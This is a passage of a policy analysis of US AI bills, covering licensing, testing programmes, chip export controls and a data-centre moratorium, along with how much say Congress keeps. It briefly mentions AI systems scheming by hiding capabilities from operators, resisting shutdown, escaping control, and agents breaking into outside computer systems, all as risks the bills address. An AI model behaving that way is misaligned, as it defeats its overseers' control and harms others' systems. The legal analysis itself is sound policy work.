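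Chilson's main complaint was about the agency's rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel an agency's rule by a joint resolution of disapproval, and major rules normally take effect only after 60 days, to give Congress time to act. The draft lets the Administrator skip the wait if a delay would leave a major security risk uncontained, though Congress could still disapprove the rule afterwards.

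The next clause weakens that power. Agencies normally cannot reissue a rule that is "substantially the same" as one Congress has disapproved. Under the draft, changing one material threshold or consequence by 20% would make a rule different enough. If Congress cancelled a rule that required a particular permit above 10²⁵ operations, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10²⁵, and Congress would have to pass another resolution, probably over another veto. Mowshowitz defended much of the rulemaking section but conceded that Chilson was right about this clause and wanted it removed.

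Two further clauses limit the courts. One states that Congress intends to give the agency broad authority, so that judges could not strike down a rule on the ground that Congress never meant to delegate so large a question. Under the other, a court could set aside a rule that makes definitions or scoring stricter only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The agency would also have to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz noticed that it would have no duty to relax thresholds that had become unnecessary.

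After passing the Act, Congress would confirm the Administrator, receive a yearly report, vote on any emergency lasting longer than a year, and be able to cancel rules, but it would not vote on permits.

### Objections to the model bill, and what became of it

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, and American courts rarely allow one. Mowshowitz dismissed the comment as the kind of thing Cato writes about every bill.

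But some supporters of strict controls take the First Amendment objection seriously. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, look for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, and they classify restrictions on open release or API access as an administrative prior restraint. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the permit for possessing weights may be easier to defend in court than the one for deployment.

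Matt Mittelsteadt objected to a clause under which courts would amend any unconstitutional part of the Act so that it still reduces major security risks as far as the Constitution permits. He read the clause as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought it sensible for courts to preserve what Congress intended, though he admitted he might have misunderstood the law. The clause would still have judges write rules that no legislator had voted for.

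The draft is also hard to reconcile with open models. Judges must weigh the benefits of openness and may not automatically reject such a model. But a developer that publishes its weights gives up control after release, so it would score poorly on most of the deployment rubric. Mowshowitz concluded that no high-concern model with open weights could honestly pass. He accepted that result but thought the draft should have made it explicit.

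Others doubted that the agency could do the job. Robins thought the system depended heavily on senior officials who embraced its purpose. Robins also cited a recent Google paper as a sign that developers might already be able to train frontier models on scattered computers, which no hardware permit would catch. Mowshowitz shared the worry but expected this method to remain inefficient for some time. An acquaintance of Mowshowitz with political campaign experience found the draft very professional but would have given the work to an existing agency. Critics also said the draft's definitions would soon be out of date, and the Center replied that a Deputy Administrator for Standards would be responsible for updating the rules.

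The draft had no congressional sponsor when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a LessWrong forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy had offered the text to congressional offices to use in whole or in part, and it made the same offer a year later with a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents this second draft, which keeps the permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers but bases the permits on audits by independent private firms.

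### How Romney's licensing plan became a power to forbid

A week after the Center's release, Romney, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine sent their own plan to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The plan was narrower, and Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described it as dealing only with extreme risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney called it a starting point for discussion, and the senators invited comments until 17 May.

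The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, proposed licensing models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Developers would notify an oversight body before starting a training run and get a licence before release. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model might be licensed for open release and a riskier one only for vetted customers. The senators left open whether the oversight body should be a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several agencies. The framework was only a proposal and never had legal force, although AGORA labels it as enacted.

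Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire joined the four senators in December, and they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on the 19th. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* presents the bill as based on the framework, but the U.S. Senate's text of the bill contains neither the notice before training nor the licence before release.

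The bill would instead have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with an authorised budget of $50 million. The President would appoint an Under Secretary with national security experience to run it, with the Senate's consent. The threshold stayed at 10²⁶ operations. Every two years the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to Congress, based on what models could do in the listed areas of risk. The bill does not expressly let the Secretary make those changes, so apparently only a new Act could alter the threshold. This is the main way Congress would keep more control than under the Center's draft.

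A covered model must be "accessible to users in the United States", but a model in training or awaiting its first release does not yet meet that condition. The bill is clearly meant to cover such models, because it defines a developer as someone who takes steps to begin a training run and requires an evaluation before deployment. A company could still have argued in court that the law did not apply to them.

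### The same model under the Senate bill

The developer with the model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not need permission to train it. It would have to follow the Office's standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and federal cybersecurity standards, and report on how it had done so. The government would probably learn of the data centre, because owners would have to report any site with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A site of that size would take about 35 days to train the model if it ran constantly at full capacity. The bill would not let the Office halt a training run just because the run alarmed it.

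After training, the company can use the model internally, since "deploy" means providing access outside the developer's custody. Before releasing the model, the company must test it with an evaluation the Office has designed, notify the Under Secretary in writing and submit the results.

The Under Secretary may then start a review but does not have to. In a review, officials assess the developer's results against standard rubrics and decide whether the developer has done enough to prevent outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. They must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice and tell the developer the outcome within another five days. If the remaining risks to national security are too high, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment.

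The bill would therefore let the Office forbid a release, but only after a review. The developer would receive an explanation and could ask the Office for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Office would have 90 days to complete the new review, and the Secretary would have the same time to confirm or change the decision. Both routes stay inside the Department of Commerce, and the bill creates no special appeal to a court. Congress would have no vote but would receive yearly statistics on the number of reviews and their outcomes.

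If the Office misses its 90-day deadline, the developer may release the model. The bill has no clause on missed deadlines, and it forbids deployment only of a model that the Under Secretary "has prohibited". It also does not require the developer to wait during a review. The Secretary could make regulations on the timing of developers' duties, and might have used them to create a waiting period. Without such a rule, a company could send its notice and publish the weights on the same day, and a later prohibition could not recall the copies.

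The text is also unclear on whether the Office could still prohibit a model after the 90 days. The five-day limit for announcing a prohibition starts when the review ends, so the Under Secretary could argue that a late review still counts, while the developer could argue that the power to prohibit the model had expired.

Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carries up to 10 years in prison. A company that skips the evaluation or the notice faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. The criminal penalty applies only after a prohibition, so a developer that never notifies the Office avoids it, the same flaw Mowshowitz found in the Center's draft. The maximum fine comes to $365 million a year, which is a large sum for a start-up but perhaps acceptable to a leading company.

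### What supporters and critics made of the Senate plan

The most substantial criticism concerned the senators' choice of risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence, welcomed the framework as one of the first in Congress to address extreme risks. But its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that the plan dealt with misuse and neglected the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

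The senators did not take up this point in the bill. They added radiological risks to the list but barred the Under Secretary from requiring the evaluation to test for any risk not on it. If tests showed that a model resisted being shut down, the Office could prohibit the model only by linking that behaviour to a listed threat, such as a cyberattack. The Under Secretary would have to study unforeseen risks and report on them to Congress, which could then widen the law. MIRI had also praised the senators' emphasis on international coordination, but the bill contains no provision for it.

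Supporters made the bill sound stronger than its text on misalignment and testing. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the bill would guard against misuse and misalignment, and that the Office would evaluate and test models before deployment. The text covers misalignment only where it produces a listed risk. The Office designs the tests, but the developer runs them, and the Office decides whether to review the results.

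In the trade press, by contrast, FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* understated the new office's power by describing it as a way to assist frontier developers. Federal experts could have offered them technical help, but the Under Secretary could also have kept their products off the market.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and the tracker in FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) records no action after introduction. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after it was introduced. Romney, who had not stood for re-election, left the Senate the same day.

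## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, nearly nine months after Romney's bill lapsed. Their 2023 framework had called for licences. This bill would instead require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would forbid them to deploy a model if they refused. Under the bill's wording, a developer could take part, do badly in every test and still release the model, although some news reports described the bill as creating a federal approval system.

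### Which developers the bill covers and what they must do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Counting both stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by training with integers. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This could also cover a company that buys a large model or heavily reworks someone else's. The bill makes no exception for small companies or models already on sale.

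Section 4 requires developers to participate in the programme and to hand over the materials it needs when the Secretary of Energy asks. These may include the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. Anyone who violates any of these rules must pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

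The bill defines deployment in the usual way and expressly includes open-source release, so the ban does not cover internal use. But the two duties apply whether or not a model is deployed, so a company that kept a model internal would still have to take part and would owe the daily fine if it withheld the weights.

The bill does not forbid training or require permission for it. It may require developers to join the programme before training starts, because it defines a developer to include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". But it covers a system only if the system "was trained" above the threshold, so a company could argue that it has no covered system until the run passes that point. Even if the company had to join before training, the Department could not stop the run.

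The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would offer classified tests to measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", with testers attacking the system as skilled criminals or spies might. Independent assessors would take part where feasible. The incidents include:

- loss of control over a system
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding what it can do
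- weaponisation by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government
- threats to critical infrastructure
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets

MIRI had criticised Romney's plan for neglecting systems that escape control, and this list covers them. It also covers much more, because "loss of control" includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers", which chatbots often do. Such a broad definition does little harm in a programme that only collects data, but if Congress later used the same list to decide which models to refuse a licence, hardly any current model could qualify.

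### The difference between taking part and approval

A developer may deploy a model once it is "in compliance with subsection (a)", which contains the two duties. The bill has no application form, pass mark, grounds for refusal or certificate. After the tests, the programme gives the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures. It also develops containment protocols, but these are only "recommended". A developer could release a model immediately even if the report showed that it had tried to deceive its testers.

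The bill would therefore require developers to take part in testing and reporting, and would ban deployment by those that refuse. It would not require approval, because no named body has to give permission. That makes it weaker than Romney's bill, which would have let an official prohibit a model after a review. But it would have the government do the testing, which Romney's bill left to the developer.

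The bill contains neither safety criteria nor a government clearance, but press accounts often reported otherwise. Nextgov called it a "federal approval framework", wrote that a model could not go on the market until it met "required safety criteria", and described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer had demonstrated compliance, although the bill does not require the developer to prove anything to the Department before a release.

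Other descriptions were more accurate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a duty to submit models for government testing before they reach the market. This is roughly right, though the bill does not expressly require the tests to be finished by then. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the office of Senator Hawley, a sponsor of the bill, gave the most modest account, describing a duty to "submit product information" before deployment.

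The bill does not define "participate", which could still bring it closer to an approval requirement. A Secretary might claim that a developer has not participated until the Department finishes its tests, which have no deadline. The Secretary could also keep asking for more material, as long as it was needed for the programme. An official could use either method to delay a model without ever refusing it, and a delay of a few months could use up most of the model's commercial life.

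The developer could fairly reply that the bill only requires the programme to "offer" testing. On that reading, a developer complies once it has joined the programme and answered every request. The bill doesn't give the Secretary a general rulemaking power that could settle the question, and it creates no special appeal for a developer that disagrees, so the dispute would probably go to court.

The ban also applies to the developer rather than a particular system, since it forbids any person to deploy an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance". A company that withheld the weights of one model might therefore be barred from releasing any of its other covered models, which would give the Department a strong means of obtaining information.

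### The four places where Congress keeps a role

Congress would have no vote on individual systems. It would keep a part in four other matters, and the effect of doing nothing differs between them:

| Matter | Congress's part | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New definition of covered systems | Pass a joint resolution approving the Secretary's proposal | The 10²⁶ threshold stays |
| Plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days | Receive it and decide whether to legislate | No permanent system; the programme continues |
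| Yearly updates to the plan | Receive them | The same |
| End of the programme after seven years | Renew it | The programme ends, with an unclear effect on the deployment ban |

The definition is the only matter on which the executive must obtain Congress's approval. The Secretary could propose a different amount of computation, or propose replacing computation with a test of capabilities, but neither change would take effect without a joint resolution of approval. The Center for AI Policy's first draft would have let its agency change the threshold without Congress. Under the Act, the Secretary could not act alone to raise the threshold to exempt a company or lower it to cover a dangerous smaller model. This arrangement should be fairly safe from a *Chadha* challenge, since Congress would be voting on a proposal that had not yet changed anyone's rights.

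The bill provides no fast track for the resolution, so 41 senators could block it. An outdated threshold might then stay in place for years, while the programme had to offer tests for a growing number of models.

The plan for permanent oversight returns to licensing. In it, the Secretary must recommend standards, certification procedures, "licensing requirements" and oversight structures to Congress. Even a Secretary who disliked licensing would have to address it, but could recommend a very light form. The plan must also cover monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding that permanent oversight would need. If the programme started on the last permitted day, the Department would have only 270 days of results to draw on.

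The bill does not require Congress to vote on the plan or hold a hearing on it. If Congress ignored the recommendations, developers would continue to release models after taking part in the tests. The bill sets no penalty for a Secretary who sends the plan late or not at all. After sending the plan, the Secretary must update it at least once a year, which would mean about six updates before the programme ended.

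The bill reverses the order of Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework, which put the licensing body first. The government would test models before Congress decides whether to require licences and on what terms. The programme's stated purpose is to supply Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights". This leaves more of the licensing decision to elected legislators than the framework did, but until they make it, companies still choose whether to release their models.

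### Whether the deployment ban would survive the programme

The programme ends seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress". This expiry clause is in section 5 and applies only to "the program". The duty to take part, the ban on deployment and the fine are in section 4, which has no expiry date. If Congress let the programme lapse, the law would still forbid developers to deploy without taking part in it.

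If developers had no programme to join, a literal reading of the Act would make compliance impossible. By doing nothing, Congress would have made every release of a system above 10²⁶ operations illegal until it changed the law. A court could instead hold that developers had no duty left to fulfil, in which case the ban would remain in the statute but have no effect.

The second reading is more plausible. Developers have to provide only what is "necessary to carry out the program", so their duty cannot outlast the programme. The purposes in section 2 are about gathering evidence, and a court would probably want clearer wording before concluding that Congress meant to shut down the frontier AI market when the evidence-gathering stopped. But a company that relied on this reading would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day if the court disagreed.

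A similar problem arises at the beginning, because section 4 has no delayed start. It would apply from enactment, up to 90 days before developers had a programme to join. If a Secretary never set up the programme, the uncertainty would continue indefinitely. Adding a sentence to section 4 that limits the ban to periods when the programme is operating would solve both problems.

Renewal would take a new law, which the President could veto. Under the second reading, a President could end the testing this way unless Congress overrode the veto. Under the literal reading, a veto would leave the industry under a ban, so the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for renewal.

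### Superintelligence and the nationalisation clause

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. The definition also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to have all three characteristics. On performance, the bill sets a lower bar than the usual idea of superintelligence, because the AI needs only to match people, not clearly surpass them.

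The bill does not ban such systems. It requires the programme to help Congress assess whether AI could reach superintelligence, and to develop options for "preventing or managing" it if it seems likely to arise. These include "potential nationalization", in which the government would take ownership of AI companies or their systems.

The clause provides only for drafting options. It would not let the Secretary take over a company, which would require Congress to pass another law. The bill does not specify who judges whether superintelligence "seems likely", though the Department presumably would. It also does not expressly require the programme to send these options to Congress, but they would probably appear in the plan, which must include oversight measures for "scenarios of imminent concern".

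The weakness of this arrangement is that it is slow. If the Department concluded that a company was close to superintelligence, it could only write to Congress, not suspend the work while Congress deliberated. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would be faster, but it would give the first decision to a member of the President's cabinet.

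### What a year of violations would cost

The minimum fine for a full year is $365 million. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the fine would equal about two days' revenue. A developer that expected a new model to bring in billions could treat the minimum as a business cost.

The government could seek more than the minimum penalty, because the bill sets no maximum. It might also argue that a company that deploys without taking part commits two violations, one of the duty to participate and one of the ban on deploying without doing so. That would double the minimum to $730 million a year. Romney's bill used the same daily figure as a maximum but also allowed prison sentences. S. 2938 has no prison sentence and does not mention court orders to stop a deployment.

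The minimum penalty could ruin a small company, and the bill gives no one the power to reduce it for a start-up or an honest mistake. Few small companies can afford to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, but some might own or substantially modify such a model.

### Support and objections

Blumenthal supported the bill because, he said, AI companies had rushed to market with products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing". Hawley argued that the tests would give Congress and the public information about the risks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also supported Romney's bill, called the new bill a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the group stressed that developers would have to submit systems to be tested for weaponisation and loss of control.

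Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog about chemical plant security, read the bill more sceptically. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, observed that the bill does not allow the Department to regulate developers. He still called it a "de facto regulatory scheme", because a developer must supply information or pay a penalty. He predicted that it would become active regulation and noted that nothing in the bill prohibits this.

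Coyle is right that the demand for information gives the Department influence. His point about the missing prohibition is weaker, because a federal agency can make binding rules only with authority from Congress, and this bill grants very little. The greater risk of regulation by stealth comes from the bill's failure to define "participate".

Coyle also objected that the bill does not limit the Department's sharing of developers' information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. That Act's exemptions for trade secrets and classified material should protect most of this information from public requests, but they would not stop the Department from passing a model's weights to another agency. The Department would also become a tempting target for theft if it held copies of several companies' best models. It has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but the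 bill sets no security standard for what developers give it.

Finally, Coyle pointed out that the bill provides no new money. Frontier testing needs specialists and substantial computing power, and the Department would have to pay for both from its existing budget. Blumenthal had raised the same concern about regulators in 2023.

Axios reported that the White House was already raising the familiar objection about competition with China when the senators introduced the bill. This objection is stronger against a licensing law than against S. 2938, which would let any developer that took part release its model, though the developer would have to disclose information and might face a delay.

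By September 2026 some supporters of regulation wanted much more than the bill provides. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Consumer Reports asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They described these as the minimum for a federal law. S. 2938 would not meet that minimum because it sets no binding standards, requires independent assessments only where feasible, and does not ban internal use.

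### Senator Blackburn's draft federal law

The programme reappeared in March 2026 in a much larger draft federal AI law proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate...* (2026), whose full title has the initials TRUMP AMERICA AI, also covers chatbots, children's safety online, copyright, job losses and the repeal of Section 230.

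Title VI of the draft copies the operative provisions of S. 2938 almost word for word. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, the joint resolution, the two duties, the ban, the minimum fine, the nationalisation clause and the seven-year limit. Blackburn replaced the definition of AI with one from a 2020 Act, but the wording is so similar that the change should make little difference. She also left out the section on purposes. Without it, a court deciding what happens to the ban after seven years would lack one of the best arguments for treating the ban as having no effect.

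A developer that refused to take part in the programme could also face greater liability under Title VII of the draft, which would let people sue developers for harm caused by AI products and would treat a product as defective if it did not comply with an applicable safety statute. An injured person could argue that Title VI is such a statute and that a model released outside the programme is therefore defective. The developer would reply that Title VI places duties on companies and sets no safety standard for products. A developer that took part could still be sued, because a court could find a product defective even if it complied with every safety statute.

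### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action, and LegiPlex, another bill tracker, had found no companion bill in the House. In November 2025, AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed Blumenthal as the only cosponsor.

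The sponsors tried to revive the bill in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. They wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its recess, which ran past the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

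Senators including Majority Leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee holding S. 2938, were meanwhile negotiating a different bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a plan to let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing how the government might block the release of a model it considered unsafe, with a role for the federal courts. Such a power would go further than anything in S. 2938, though developers could still release a model unless the government acted.

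Hawley had moved back towards liability, the remedy he preferred in 2023. At a hearing on 30 September he promoted a bill to make companies and users liable for damage caused by reckless design or use of AI agents, and rejected proposals that would let the companies help write the rules (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

If Congress does not pass S. 2938 before 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto.

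## Bills on chip exports and data centres that give Congress a later say

None of the licensing bills would let Congress vote on a particular model, and S. 2938 would require congressional approval only to change the definition of a covered system. Two other bills from the same Congress come closer to a vote on individual decisions, though they control chips and data centres rather than AI systems. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing sales of advanced chips to China and other rival countries. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, would stop construction of AI data centres until a new law allows it.

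### Which chip exports the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China their H200 and MI325X chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how this reversed years of policy under both parties. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that month, and his committee passed an amended version in January by 42 votes to 2. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced their version, S. 4456, in April 2026.

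The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require a licence for each export of a covered chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries from an existing export-control list. The requirement would depend on the buyer as well as the destination, so a seller would need a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. A chip is covered if it is designed or marketed for data centres and exceeds set levels of processing performance or memory bandwidth. American developers could still buy covered chips freely.

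The bill treats the most powerful chips more strictly. The Department would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, and the President could not waive this rule. Restricted chips include those with more than four times the processing performance threshold for a covered chip, and any new chip, first marketed after 1 January 2026, that reaches the covered threshold. Khawam explains that the provision on new chips stops companies from designing products to fall just below the limit, as Nvidia had done with an earlier chip.

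This is close to a statutory prohibition, but officials could eventually loosen it. Two years after sending Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, the Department could change the technical limits if a committee of agencies agreed and the change would not harm national security. It would first have to consult two congressional committees, but they could not block the change. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) therefore correctly described the House committee's version as a ban of "at least two years" on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

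The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips and make the Department refuse new ones until 14 days after Congress receives the same strategy. It sets no deadline for submitting the strategy, so the executive would decide when the freeze ends.

### What Congress could do after receiving notice

Once the freeze ended, the Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips. The period would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, which covers the summer recess. The committees would receive the application and the proposed licence, including the number of chips, the buyer and any conditions.

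The Department would also have to certify that the sale would not harm national security, the supply of chips to American buyers or the US lead in total computing power. Another certificate would have to state that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, a rival country's military or intelligence services. This requirement could restrain the executive more than the waiting period does. Khawam notes that the Defense Department already lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so an official could hardly give that certificate honestly for a sale to Tencent. But S. 4456 creates no way to challenge a false certificate.

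S. 4456 does not provide for a resolution to block a licence. Congress would get information and time, but it would have to pass an ordinary bill to stop a sale. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports S. 4456, accurately summarises this part as a requirement for certifications and notification.

The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), goes further. The Department could not issue a licence if, within 30 days of receiving the certification, Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval prohibiting the export. The Senate would consider the resolution under the fast-track rules for arms sales, so opponents could not filibuster it. In the House, it would get priority only after the committee had reported it, so an unwilling chair could hold it back.

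Mast offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the resolution but drops the fast track, so senators could filibuster it. It also lengthens the notice period to 60 days in summer, but Congress would still have only 30 days to enact the resolution.

Congress may have less than the full 30 days to pass a resolution, because "enacts" also covers the President's decision to sign or veto it. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide. If Congress sent over a resolution on day 20, the President could hold it until the 30 days had run out. Congress could still override a later veto, but by then the Department might have issued the licence and the chips might have left the country.

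None of these texts would require Congress to approve a licence, and if Congress did nothing the sale could go ahead. Press accounts made Congress's power sound greater. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that exports would "require approvals from Congress". The sponsors' summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* correctly refers to a joint resolution of disapproval.

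FDD Action points out that the House bill is modelled on the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that process, none of which has blocked a sale. He argues that Congress exerts its influence earlier. The State Department informs the committees in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally holds back a sale if a senior member objects.

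The informal system depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed such an objection and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips, since the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes its purpose. Without that custom, Congress would have 30 days to block an export, using a resolution that it could hardly ever turn into law.

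### The objection that a congressional veto would help China

The activist Laura Loomer called the House bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). She objected that it took control of chip exports away from President Trump and gave Congress a veto. She warned that if the Democrats won the House, their leader Hakeem Jeffries could approve sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post accusing the bill of limiting the President's authority. Mast replied that this "isn't a serious argument" and called it Nvidia's lobbying material.

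Loomer was wrong about what the veto could do. Under Mast's bill Congress could block a licence but not issue one, so no Speaker could approve a sale the President opposed. The 30-day wait would delay only approvals. Jeffries later took the opposite side from the one she had predicted. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that in November 2026, when he was about to become Speaker, he said he strongly supported the restrictions on chip sales to China in the Senate's defence bill. Sacks had a better point about presidential authority, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Presidents control exports only under laws Congress has passed.

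A more serious version of the objection is that the restrictions would help Chinese chip suppliers. Former congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued this in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, citing the satellite controls of 1998 as a warning. Sacks has similarly argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, while strict controls encourage China to build its own.

Supporters answer that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips. According to Khawam, the administration's January rule could let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice its expected domestic production in 2026. That supports restricting sales now, but it doesn't show whether the controls would speed up Chinese production over ten years. The market argument also applies mainly to the ban on the best chips, and is weak against a 30-day wait, which does not by itself stop any sale.

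WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Banks had got the Act into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The Korea Times reported that the White House contributed provisions on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres but did not endorse the Act.

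Pressure to keep the chip measure in the final bill grew in November amid allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, had helped supply restricted chips to China. At the start of December, Lau and colleagues wrote that members were still pushing for tighter export controls. An earlier chip bill by Banks and Warren had reached the same stage in 2025. The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it in the face of White House opposition.

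### What would end the data-centre moratorium

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on 25 March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the bill would pause the construction of data centres, so companies could keep training and releasing models in those they already had.

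The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would forbid anyone to start, continue or upgrade an AI data centre. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fine or criminal penalty.

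No agency could end the moratorium by finding that AI had become safe. It would last until one or more new laws met a list of conditions and expressly terminated it. Those laws would have to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity
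- the economic gains from AI benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no government subsidy, create union jobs, and are subject to approval or rejection by the communities they affect

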